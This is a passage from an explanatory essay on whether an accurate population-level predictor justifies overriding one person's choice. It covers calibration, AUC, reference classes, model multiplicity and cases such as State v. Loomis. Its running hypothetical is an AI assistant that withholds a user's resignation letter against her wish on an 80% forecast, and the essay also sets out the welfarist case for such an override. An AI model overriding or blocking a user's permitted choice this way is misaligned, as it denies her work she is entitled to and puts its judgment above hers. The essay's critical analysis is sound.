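# Population-Level Accuracy and Justified Intervention in an Individual Life

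## What an accurate predictor says about one person

A predictor is any rule, statistical model or AI system that turns facts about a person into a forecast about that person. Courts, hospitals, schools and banks use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk scores in pre-trial decisions. Developers test predictors on large groups of past cases, but the people who act on the forecasts are usually deciding whether to refuse one person something that person wants. A predictor's accuracy across the group may or may not justify that refusal. Statisticians have studied how accurate predictors are, while moral philosophers have studied when refusing someone is justified.

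Both problems come up in an invented example, the resignation case. A user asks her AI assistant to send her employer a letter of resignation. The assistant has accurate records of past users with her profile who resigned, and 80% of them rated their lives lower a year later, so it withholds the letter.

The assistant here overrides the user. An override is an act by an assistant that blocks, delays, alters or reports a user's choice against the user's stated wish. Holding the letter until Monday, softening its wording or tipping off her manager would also be overrides, but telling her about the 80% and then sending the letter would not.

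It is also paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines by three conditions: interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, no consent from that person, and that person's good as the only reason. The resignation case meets all three. It would not be paternalism if the assistant held the letter back because it libelled a colleague, since the override would be for someone else's sake. Nor would it be if she had asked the assistant last month to stop her from quitting in a temper, since she would have consented.

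The interference condition is the hardest to establish here, since she can presumably still print the letter and hand it in. Fahmy, in *Kantian Perspectives*, adopts a broader definition from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, on which an act can be paternalistic without restricting anyone's freedom. An act is paternalistic if one party substitutes its judgment for another's, for the other's good, because it believes its own judgment is better. On that definition, her ability to print the letter doesn't affect whether the act is paternalistic.

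A welfarist, who judges acts by how well people's lives go, can defend the assistant. The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues that people reason badly about how to reach their own goals, and that stopping them is right when, and only when, it gives them more than it takes away. But she is writing about laws, such as a ban on cigarettes, and wants an elected government to interfere rather than individuals acting on their own. A defender of the assistant has to apply her test without the elected government. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, discusses AI and takes a milder position. He thinks AI "choice engines" could make consumers considerably better off by countering biases and poor information, but he insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things.

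The Kantian critic objects to overriding a person's choice. For Fahmy, a competent adult has the authority to choose her own ends and means because she is a moral agent, however imperfectly she reasons. Interfering for her own good is therefore objectionable even when the person interfering knows better. This critic could accept a forecast of 80%, or of 99%, and object just as much, whereas the welfarist's whole defence of intervening depends on that number.

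AI researchers have begun to take up the same dispute. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term good, and counts this among the field's underexplored problems. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' well-being, answers the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose how much the model pushes back, see brief reasons for the pushback, and be able to turn it down, but the user in the resignation case has no such setting.

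### Calibration, AUC and R²

"Accurate" can mean several things, and a predictor can do well on one measure while failing another.

Forecasts are calibrated if about 80% of the people who get a forecast of 80% have the outcome, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose ten people get a forecast of 80% and ten others get 30%. If eight of the first ten and three of the second ten end up worse off, the forecasts are calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this moderate calibration and distinguish it from a much weaker property, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall rate. The weaker property is easy to satisfy by accident. If three of the first ten and eight of the second ten ended up worse off instead, the average forecast of 55% would still match the overall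 rate of 11 in 20, even though the group with the higher forecast did better. A stronger property requires the forecasts to match the observed rate for every combination of facts that the predictor uses, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as practically unachievable.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking. It is the chance that a predictor scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose five people resigned. Three did worse, with scores of 90, 70 and 40, and two did not, with scores of 60 and 20. Pairing each person who did worse with each person who did not gives six pairs. The person who did worse has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as one half, as in the definition in *Reasoning About Generalization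 via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

An AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can be excellent even when the forecasts are wrong. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, though no forecast would be above 9%. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had a milder version of this problem. When Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, so it put them in roughly the right order. But its forecasts were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than they implied.

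R² is the share of the variation in an outcome across people that a predictor accounts for. Say four people rate their lives 4, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Guessing the average, 6, for everyone misses by 2, 0, 0 and 2, and the squares of those misses add up to 8. A predictor that forecasts 5, 6, 6 and 7 misses by 1, 0, 0 and 1, and those squares add up to 2. The predictor reduces the total squared error from 8 to 2, a 75% reduction, so its R² is 0.75.

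Real figures for life satisfaction are well below that. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, and concluded that individual-level models can feasibly reach an R² of at most about 0.30 with survey data. In the four-person example, that would reduce the error from 8 to 5.6.

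### The same forecast for everyone

If 100 past users with the profile from the resignation case all resigned and 80 did worse, a rule could give each of them an 80% chance of doing worse.

The rule is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the people with a forecast of 80% did worse. If it must answer yes or no, it always predicts "worse" and is right 80% of the time. But its AUC is 0.5, because it gives everyone the same forecast and so can't distinguish any two people. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one person who did worse and one who did not, and each pair is a tie, which counts as one half.

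Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, observe that a model which always returns a group's base rate (how common the outcome is in that group) is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate the people in it. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) notes that the base rate is the only constant prediction that is calibrated. A rule that gave all 100 users 70% would not be.

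For comparison, here are three other sets of forecasts for the same 100 people.

| Forecasts | Calibrated | Right as a yes-or-no answer | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everyone | yes | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 96% for fifty people, 64% for the other fifty | yes | 80% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 51% for the 80 who do worse, 49% for the 20 who do not | no | 100% | 1 | −0.5 |
| 100% for the 80 who do worse, 0% for the 20 who do not | yes | 100% | 1 | 1 |

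The R² column counts "worse" as 1 and "not worse" as 0, and compares each predictor's squared errors with those of the constant forecast, which total 16. In the second row, 48 of the first fifty people and 32 of the second fifty do worse. The squared errors total 13.44, so R² is 1 − 13.44/16, or 0.16. The third row adapts an extreme case from Petersen and colleagues. Its predictor sorts people perfectly, but its forecasts are so far from the outcomes that the squared errors total about 24 and R² is negative.

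The first two rows matter most for the resignation case. Calibration and accuracy don't distinguish these predictors, since both are calibrated and right 80% of the time. Yet the second has found fifty people for whom resigning almost always went with a worse year, and fifty for whom it did so about two times in three. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a starker example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated cancer model assigns a group of people a risk of 60%, and 60% of them do have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. They call the error from giving one number to people whose real chances differ "grouping loss". If 96% and 64% were the real chances here, grouping loss would make up 2.56 of the constant forecast's 16 units of error, and a calibration check would not detect it.

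The assistant's 80% is a constant forecast of this kind, since everyone with the user's profile gets it. It might belong to a larger system that gives each of hundreds of profiles its own rate and ranks users well enough to have a high AUC overall. Among people who share her profile, that system's AUC would still be 0.5, because it can't rank people who all get the same number.

Published accuracy figures need the same care. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.8% accuracy for models trained on a Danish government survey of about 19,000 people to tell the content from the discontent. Another of their models, run without correcting for how few people were discontent, reached 94.1% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 48.5%. Macro F1 averages a score for each of the two labels, so a model that never finds the rarer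 one does badly. Labelling every respondent "content" would give the same two figures, since 94.1% of the sample were content, so a model could exceed 90% accuracy without being able to tell the two groups apart.

The 93.8% model has an AUC of 0.89, so it does distinguish content people from discontented ones, which its accuracy alone could not show. But it estimates how content people are when they answer the survey, which is different from how they will feel a year after quitting a job.

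### From the forecast to the withheld letter

None of these measures, however good, is a reason to act. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, use a bank as an example. A forecast that an applicant will repay has no effect on the applicant until the bank adds a rule for turning forecasts into loans, and that rule depends on other things, such as the interest rate and the bank's goals. They are writing about institutions, where one department may build the model and another may make the decisions. In the resignation case, the forecast and the rule are inside one product, which makes the rule easy to overlook. Somebody chose that rule, which is something like "withhold the letter if the forecast is 80% or more", and it did not come from the records of past users.

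Van Calster and colleagues argue that good calibration and a good AUC don't show that a model is fit to guide decisions about surgery, and that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. Liu and colleagues report that some systems already in use in courts, schools and hospitals fail to improve people's outcomes even though the models predict well on their training data.

To get from "80% of past users with her profile did worse" to a justified override, the assistant needs each of these to be true:

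1. **The group is the right one.** She belongs to many groups besides "users with this profile", and their rates may differ. Calibration over one group does not carry over to all the others: *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that for any imperfect predictor there is some group on which its scores fail.
2. **The number is stable.** Another model with the same overall accuracy, or the same model after training on slightly different records, would also put her near 80%.
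3. **Enough of the outcome is predictable.** The facts in her profile go far enough towards settling how her next year will turn out, and what they leave open is small enough to live with.
4. **The threshold is right.** 80% is high enough to act on, given the cost of stopping someone who would have been fine and the cost of letting someone go who will be miserable.
5. **Withholding the letter would help.** She would be better off a year from now if the assistant kept the letter than if it sent it.
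6. **She may be treated this way.** An assistant is entitled to stop an adult from resigning, for her own good, on evidence of this sort. For Conly a favourable balance of costs and benefits would settle that. For Fahmy no forecast could.

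## Whether group frequencies apply to a single case

The user in the resignation case could object that the assistant's 80% figure describes other people. Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) makes the same objection to the risk scores that American judges consult in sentencing. It argues that tools built on group statistics "cannot make predictions about individual defendants". If that is right, the case for withholding the letter fails, whatever the comparison group or threshold.

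### Peirce's two packs

The American philosopher Charles Peirce posed a puzzle about this in 1878. A person must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and a black one, and the other has 25 black cards and a red one. A red card sends her to eternal happiness and a black card to eternal misery, and she never draws again. Peirce agreed that she would be a fool not to choose the mostly red pack, but he found it hard to explain why.

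Peirce's account of probability is difficult to apply to a single case. For him, an inference is probable if inferences of that kind turn out true in a certain proportion of cases over the long run. Suppose a woman wants a red card and chooses a pack with 25 red cards and one black. The inference that such a pack will give her a red card turns out true about 96% of the time over many draws. But she draws only once, and if she gets the black card, it is no comfort that the method usually works. Counting all the other gambles of her life doesn't help either, since their number is limited and they might go badly too.

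Peirce answered that a logical person can't care only about her own fate. She has to identify her interests with those of an unlimited community, for whom the long run exists. Always choosing the mostly red pack works for that community, whatever happens to her.

Peirce's view doesn't seem right. Even if she is thoroughly selfish, or the last person alive, she should still choose the mostly red pack, and her reason has to do with what will happen to her. Peirce also needed the community to go on indefinitely, which he admitted was only a hope.

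His answer suits the assistant better than the user. An assistant that handles thousands of resignation letters has something close to a long run, so its developer can expect the forecast to come true about four times in five, but the user is resigning from this job only once. Since the override is supposed to be for her good alone, success with thousands of other users is not by itself a reason that concerns her.

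### Meehl's revolvers

The psychologist Paul Meehl answered clinicians who objected that aggregate figures were irrelevant because each person they treated was unique. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The choice matters to a prisoner who wants to live, even though he will pull the trigger only once.

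This answers the objection that frequencies have no bearing on single cases, though it doesn't solve Peirce's puzzle, because Peirce had already granted that everyone would choose the better pack. If frequencies had no bearing, the prisoner should be indifferent, and so should a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Grove and Meehl describe a doctor who, asked how many patients die in surgery, replies that this patient is unique and surely doesn't want to be a statistic. The patient would be right to find that evasive. Grove and Meehl also think the objection is persuasive because of an assumption nobody would defend openly, that studying the individual and ignoring the statistics will reveal what is going to happen. Almost nobody can know that, so the alternative to a percentage is usually a vaguer guess.

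Still, group frequencies are easier to apply to the revolver than to the resignation, because the prisoner knows how many rounds are in each gun and nothing else about the guns matters. The assistant has only records of how other people's years went, and those people differed from the user in ways that nobody wrote down. Perhaps someone who looked closely at her could make a better prediction than one based on the records.

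Psychologists have tested that idea many times. By 1954, when Meehl reviewed the evidence, about 20 studies had compared a formula's forecasts with those of professionals. The formula was at least as accurate in every one. (Meehl had counted one study in the professionals' favour, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.) In a 1943 study, counsellors forecast college freshmen's grades after reading a long file on each student and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's high-school record was about as accurate for women and more accurate for men.

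Grove and four colleagues later carried out a much larger meta-analysis, published in full in 2000 and summarized by Grove and Meehl. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical forecasts of health or behaviour. Both methods had to make forecasts about the same people, and the formula could use only information that the professionals also had. That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. They took the median difference within each study as its result and counted a win only if that difference was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the professionals won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties.

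The ties favour the formulas more than they seem to, because the professionals had extra information in most of the studies. Training and experience made little or no difference. The 8 studies that the professionals won had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a type of forecast that people make better.

*Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later review of Meehl's work, finds that his 1954 conclusion has held up extremely well. The evidence for formulas that predict violence is less clear. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found mixed results for such tools. They also cite further work by the same researchers that suggested a bias in studies by the tools' developers.

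These results are hard to reconcile with the blunt objection. Each forecast was about one person, and formulas based on other people's outcomes matched or outperformed professionals who often knew more about that person. But the results don't resolve Peirce's puzzle, because a good track record is also a long-run frequency. They also come mostly from professionals, such as psychologists and parole boards, forecasting other people's outcomes. The user is forecasting her own life and may know things about it that an outside professional wouldn't.

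### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a single fact can defeat a good formula. In his example, a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously drop the 84%. Broken legs are so rare that nobody would have thought to include them in the formula. There may be many different rare facts of this kind, so a fair number of people could have at least one.

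Professionals often take this as permission to overrule a formula when a case seems special. Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to argue against this. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no forecasts about 100 people. They agree about 80 of them and are right about 60 of those. In the other 20 cases, the clinician thinks she has spotted a broken leg and overrules the formula, so exactly one of them is right each time. If she is right in 12 of the 20, she gets 72 forecasts right against the formula's 68. But clinicians generally don't beat formulas in the studies, so they can't usually be right when they disagree with the formula. They remember the mistakes they would have corrected and forget the ones they would have added.

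Grove and Meehl themselves point out that clinicians also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and that the resulting errors could obscure a smaller number of good exceptions. If so, clinicians should keep making exceptions, but only for strong reasons. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

They think the hip cast justifies an exception because anyone can check that the professor is in one and everyone knows how it affects a person's ability to get around. Most of what the user might tell the assistant fails at least one of these tests. If she has signed a contract for a better-paid job, the assistant can check that, but plenty of people are unhappy in better-paid jobs. If she says she just knows she will be happier, the assistant can't check that. Many of the past users presumably felt the same when they resigned, and 80% of them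 were less satisfied a year later.

She might also know something true and important that is already reflected in the 80%. For example, her manager may be a bully. If many of the past users were also leaving bullies, their outcomes already include the effect of this, even though it may seem to her to make her case special.

Some facts would pass. Suppose she is moving to a better job in the same company, and its personnel office requires a formal letter of resignation from the old one. The assistant can confirm this from her email, and anyone can see that records of people who quit their employers don't apply to her. This fact is a little weaker than the hip cast, which practically settles what the professor will do on Friday, because the transfer only removes the reason for expecting a bad year and doesn't guarantee a good one.

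### Margins of error for one person

In a more technical version of the objection, group frequencies have some bearing on individuals but are far too imprecise to use. This version comes from a dispute about violence risk tools, which assign an offender to a category and show how many people in that category committed further violence. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, point out that people use these tools to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and ask how precise the tools are in an individual case.

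Imrey and Dawid, who are statisticians, reconstruct the calculation behind this criticism. One tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorted 618 violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, were violent again. Hart and his colleagues used a standard formula for the margin of error around a proportion p observed in n people:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

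With n = 116, this gave a range of 27% to 44% for the group. Keeping the 35% but setting n to 1 gave a range of 3% to 91%, which they took to be the margin of error for one offender. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

The same calculation would make the assistant's forecast too imprecise to be useful. If the forecast is based on 100 past users, 80 of whom did worse, the range for the group is 71% to 87%. Setting n to 1 widens it to 13% to 99%.

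Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation altogether. A sample of one person contains either one reoffender or none, so the calculation's input of 0.35 reoffenders is impossible. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. If a person's true risk is 20%, a "95%" range calculated from that one person's outcome will contain the true figure only 80% of the time. Most importantly, data on other people's outcomes give a margin of error for the group's rate, and reducing n doesn't turn it into a margin of error for one person's risk.

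They go on to show that researchers couldn't work out an individual's own risk from the data anyway. In one group, everyone might have a 60% chance of reoffending. In another, 60% of people might be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. For two people drawn at random, the chances are the same in both groups: 36% that both reoffend, 48% that exactly one does, and 16% that neither does. A larger sample wouldn't help, as long as each person has only one recorded outcome. To tell the groups apart, researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraines or seizures.

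The 80% in the resignation case could mean that each past user had an 80% chance of a worse year. It could also mean that 80% of them were bound to have one and the other 20% were never going to. The assistant can't tell from its records which is true, and the user won't resign from this job enough times for anyone to measure their individual odds.

Imrey and Dawid therefore separate an "individualized" risk, which is the rate among people who resemble a given person, from an "individual" risk, which would be that person's own. These tools produce only individualized risks. The phrase "her risk" makes a fact about a reference group sound like a fact about her.

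The two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, quotes a later paper by Hart and Cooke that calls the margins of error for individuals "either large, unknown, or incalculable". Imrey and Dawid could accept "incalculable", but they deny that this makes the tools useless, since no other method, including a clinician's judgment, can supply the missing margin either. Courts that can tell high-rate groups from low-rate ones can still reduce violence, even if nobody knows which offenders would have reoffended. This is a good argument when the aim is to protect the public, but it helps the assistant less, because the assistant has to show a benefit to this user and can't point to a lower rate of regret among users in general.

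Mossman's defence applies better here, because it concerns single decisions. He imagines two sisters who bet on whether a penny from one of nine jars came from the Denver mint, and he gives the jars the same figures as the nine categories of the violence tool. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister would pay about 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She can't say what the next penny will be, but she would be silly to pay 80 cents. Her sister, who knows that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from jar to jar, would pay slightly more. Neither has made a mistake, because the right price for a single draw depends on what the bettor knows.

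### State v. Loomis

Courts have had to decide how to treat such figures. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without the owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued, among other things, that using the report meant sentencing him on group data instead of on his own character and conduct.

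The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, but its opinion, reproduced in California Courts (2024), warns judges that COMPAS scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". Judges may treat a score as one factor among several, but it can't determine the sentence. The court also quotes guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account. This guidance allows for broken-leg cases, though Grove and Meehl's evidence gives little reason to think that staff will identify them correctly.

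Taken literally, the warning goes too far. If the score had no bearing on Loomis, the court should have excluded it as irrelevant, but it called such scores helpful. The warning makes more sense if it means, as Imrey and Dawid might have put it, that the score gives the rate of reoffending among people like Loomis but not whether he will reoffend. The trial judge had conflated the two in telling Loomis that his history and the risk tools "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend".

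The ruling is about criminal sentencing and doesn't bind AI assistants. But the assistant in the resignation case wouldn't meet even this fairly lenient standard, because it decides whether to send the letter based on the 80% figure alone.

### What 3% means for one patient

Doctors face the same difficulty when they tell a patient that she has a 3% risk of a heart attack. Fuller and Flores (2015), in *The Risk GP Model*, describe the usual reasoning as two steps. A researcher measures how often something happens in a study and assumes that the rate will hold for a wider group of patients. A doctor then turns that rate into a probability for one patient. The rate measures how uncertain the doctor should be, but it doesn't show which patients will have a heart attack. The assistant also takes both steps, first from past users to present users with the same profile, and then to the individual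 user.

Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, asks what the 3% describes. Doctors usually talk as if it were a propensity, meaning a physical tendency in the patient, much as a hundred-sided die with three grey faces has a 3% tendency to land on grey. Fuller doubts that studies of groups measure this. Heart attacks may not be a matter of chance in the way that rolls of a die are. Even if they are, patients' tendencies may vary so much that the average is wrong for most of them.

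He compares the patient instead to a ball that someone has drawn from an urn without looking. The ball already has a colour, but if 3% of the balls in the urn are grey, a reasonable person should be 3% confident that this one is grey. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. On this view, the 80% is how confident the assistant should be that the user will have a worse year, given only her profile.

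This also makes Peirce's puzzle much less puzzling. The figure of 25 in 26 measures how much reason the person has to expect a red card, so it can apply to a single draw even though one draw can't display that frequency. She wants a red card and has more reason to expect one from the mostly red pack, so it is hard to see what other justification she would need for choosing it.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has not addressed the hard part. They agree that if the 3% is all a doctor knows, then 3% is the right credence. But the patient may also have diabetes, or smoke, or be an athlete, and each of those groups has a different heart-attack rate. A rational credence has to take account of everything the doctor knows, and calling it a credence doesn't tell the doctor how to combine the rates. Where nobody knows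 how two causes interact, Devanesan thinks there may be no rational credence to adopt. UC Irvine's *Epidemiological Medicine* (2026), the notice for a recent talk by Fuller, lists the wider problem of using population results in individual care among the puzzles that medicine has yet to solve.

Devanesan's point doesn't depend on any particular theory of probability, and it is the part of the user's objection that survives.

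She can't dismiss the 80% as a fact about other people, because it would be the right figure to use if her profile were all that anyone knew about her. But she also knows why she is leaving and what she is leaving for, and the assistant withheld the letter without asking her.

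## Choosing a comparison group, and models that disagree about the same person

The 80% in the resignation case depends on whom the assistant compares the user with. Suppose its records cover 1,000 people who match her in age, occupation, salary and time in the job, and 800 of them were less satisfied a year after resigning. But the user has savings and another job offer. Of the 200 people in the records who also had both, only 90, or 45%, were less satisfied.

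If the assistant uses the broad profile, it withholds the letter. If it compares her with the people who also had savings and an offer, she is slightly more likely than not to be fine, and it has no reason to interfere. She could ask it to compare her only with people who match her on everything it has recorded. There are 11 such people; suppose 4 of them did worse.

| Comparison group | Members | Did worse | Rate | 95% range |
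|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad profile | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| Broad profile, savings and another offer | 200 | 90 | 45% | 38% to 52% |
| Everything recorded | 11 | 4 | 36% | 15% to 65% |

(The ranges come from the formula in the dispute over violence risk tools.)

A reference class is the group of people whose recorded outcomes someone uses to estimate one person's chance. Everyone belongs to a huge number of groups with different rates, and nothing about a person marks one of them as the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

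The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is whether the user has one true chance of a worse year and, if so, which group's rate it equals. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once we accept that a probability always relates an outcome to a description. The user's chance is 80% given her broad profile alone and 45% given her savings and offer as well. The two figures don't conflict, just as a house can be north of one town and south of another.

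Hájek concedes that we still face the epistemological problem of which of these probabilities to rely on. The assistant can accept that both figures are correct and still not know whether to send the letter. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* quotes Hájek, who considered the main proposals for picking the right group and thought their prospects "dim".

### Narrow groups and reliable groups

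Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but statistics usually become less reliable as the group gets narrower.

The user's records illustrate the case for a narrower comparison group. If 90 of the 200 people with savings and an offer did worse (45%), then so did 710 of the other 800 (89%). The overall figure of 80% is a weighted average of these two rates and describes neither group well. An assistant that knows which group she is in has no good reason to use the average.

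But matching on more facts soon leaves too few people in each group. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each user allow more than a million combinations, so most combinations would have no members even if the assistant had hundreds of thousands of records. In the group of 11, one different outcome would have changed the rate by nine percentage points. A group that matched the user in every respect would contain only the user, whose outcome for the next year isn't known yet.

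On Reichenbach's advice, 45% looks like the best of the three figures. But the advice includes no rule for how many people make a rate reliable. Perhaps 200 is plenty and 11 is too few, but it's unclear whether 40 is enough. A statistician could avoid an abrupt cutoff by blending the rates, for instance by moving the 36% some of the way towards 45%, but would then have to choose how far to move it.

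Sometimes it isn't clear which group is narrower. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a rodeo puzzle from the philosophical literature. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only attendee who is both a Canadian and a former scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we compare him with all attendees, 10% if we compare him with the scouts and 33% if we compare him with the Canadians. Neither of the two smaller groups is a subset of the other, so we can't choose between them by taking the narrowest, and the only group inside both contains only Alfred.

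(With exactly these numbers, the puzzle has an unintended solution. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone counts twice. That can only be Alfred, who therefore paid. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended.)

Roth and Tolbert also describe an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, but all of the attendants wore uniforms. Whatever else was wrong with what she did, she used a rate for a broad group when she could see that Franklin wasn't in uniform, which made the rate irrelevant. The assistant does something similar if it relies on the 80% when its own records show that the user has savings and an offer.

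The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard, under which no further fact would divide the right group into parts with different rates. The 1,000 people with the user's broad profile fail this test, since savings and an offer divide them into groups with rates of 45% and 89%. The 200 might fail it too, if those whose offers came from a friend's company did better than the rest. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can find such a group with finite data, or even confirm that a given group is one, because the standard covers every possible way of dividing it.

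### Models with the same accuracy and different forecasts

Roth and Tolbert argue that training a machine learning model amounts to finding groups automatically. A developer who uses one still faces the problem of choosing a group, because several models with the same overall accuracy can give the same person different forecasts, which is known as model multiplicity.

Roth and Tolbert use the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will need readmission, so that it can send nurses to visit them at home. Suppose it has records of 1,000 past patients, with 250 in each of these groups:

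| | Lives alone | Lives with others |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 150 readmitted (60%) | 50 readmitted (20%) |
| Younger | 50 readmitted (20%) | 50 readmitted (20%) |

One model uses only age and predicts 40% for older patients and 20% for younger ones. Another uses only living arrangements and predicts 40% for patients who live alone and 20% for everyone else. Each prediction is the correct rate for its group, so the two models are equally well calibrated, and they also have the same AUC and squared error. But an older woman who lives with her family gets 40% from the age model and 20% from the other. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone above 30%, she gets a visit only if the hospital bought the age model.

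Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, looked for conflicts like this in real data. They compared a baseline model with every rival of the same general type that was nearly as accurate. One of their datasets concerned COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. According to *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), which summarizes their results, a rival only 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it on more than 17% of the predictions in that dataset. For 44% of the predictions, at least one rival would have given the opposite result.

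The 44% is higher because different rival models reverse different people's predictions. If one rival reverses the baseline's predictions for Ann and Bob, and another reverses those for Bob and Carla, each differs from the baseline on two people, but the choice of model affects three.

These are yes-or-no predictions, and models can agree on all of them but still estimate different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) constructs an artificial example with 400 cases in which two models give identical yes-or-no answers, but one estimates the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Whether this difference matters depends on how someone uses the estimate. An assistant that withholds letters at 80% would act the same way on both estimates, but one that sends a warning at 30% would send it only on the higher estimate.

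*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), a study in The BMJ, compared 19 models that predict cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England between 1998 and 2018. All 19 did well enough across the population, as Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* reports, but their predictions for the same patients differed. For patients whose risk a conventional calculator put at 9.5% to 10.5%, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. The researchers warned that doctors could make different treatment decisions "by arbitrarily selecting another modelling technique", according to The BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions*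 (2020).

Some of this disagreement comes from how models handle missing data rather than from a deep problem about individuals. Many patients leave a practice before the study period ends, so researchers don't know whether they later had a heart attack. Statisticians call this censoring. A model that counts someone who moved away after two years as healthy for all ten will underestimate the risk. The researchers advised against making long-term forecasts with models that ignore censoring. In the reported example, both machine learning models gave lower figures than the calculator for every patient in the range, which is what this error would produce.

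The example also suggests a way to settle the disagreement. If the calculator gives a large group of patients a risk of about 10% and a neural network gives them an average risk of 5%, the two can't both be right about the group. Someone with adequate follow-up data could check both estimates by counting how many of those patients fell ill.

### The Reconcile procedure

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure called Reconcile, which takes two models and a set of recorded outcomes. In the hospital example, it would work as follows.

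1. **Find the patients on whom the models disagree.** The hospital decides how large a gap matters, say 5 points. The models differ by more than that on 500 patients: older people who live with others and younger people who live alone.
2. **Separate them by the direction of the disagreement.** The age model gives the higher forecast to older people who live with others, and the lower one to younger people who live alone. If the hospital pooled all 500, both models would have an average forecast of 30% and the disagreement would cancel out.
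3. **Compare both models with the outcomes.** For older patients who live with others, the age model's average is 40% and the other model's is 20%. Of these 250 patients, 50 were readmitted, or 20%, so the age model is wrong about them.
4. **Correct the worse model.** The hospital lowers the age model's forecast for this group by 20 points.
5. **Repeat.** Younger patients who live alone get 20% from the age model and 40% from the living-arrangements model. Their actual rate is also 20%, so this time the hospital corrects the living-arrangements model. The two models now agree on everyone.

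The procedure can't go on forever, because every correction makes one of the models more accurate. If a model's average forecast for a group is off by some amount, shifting its forecasts by that amount reduces its average squared error by

(the group's share of the population) × (the amount)²

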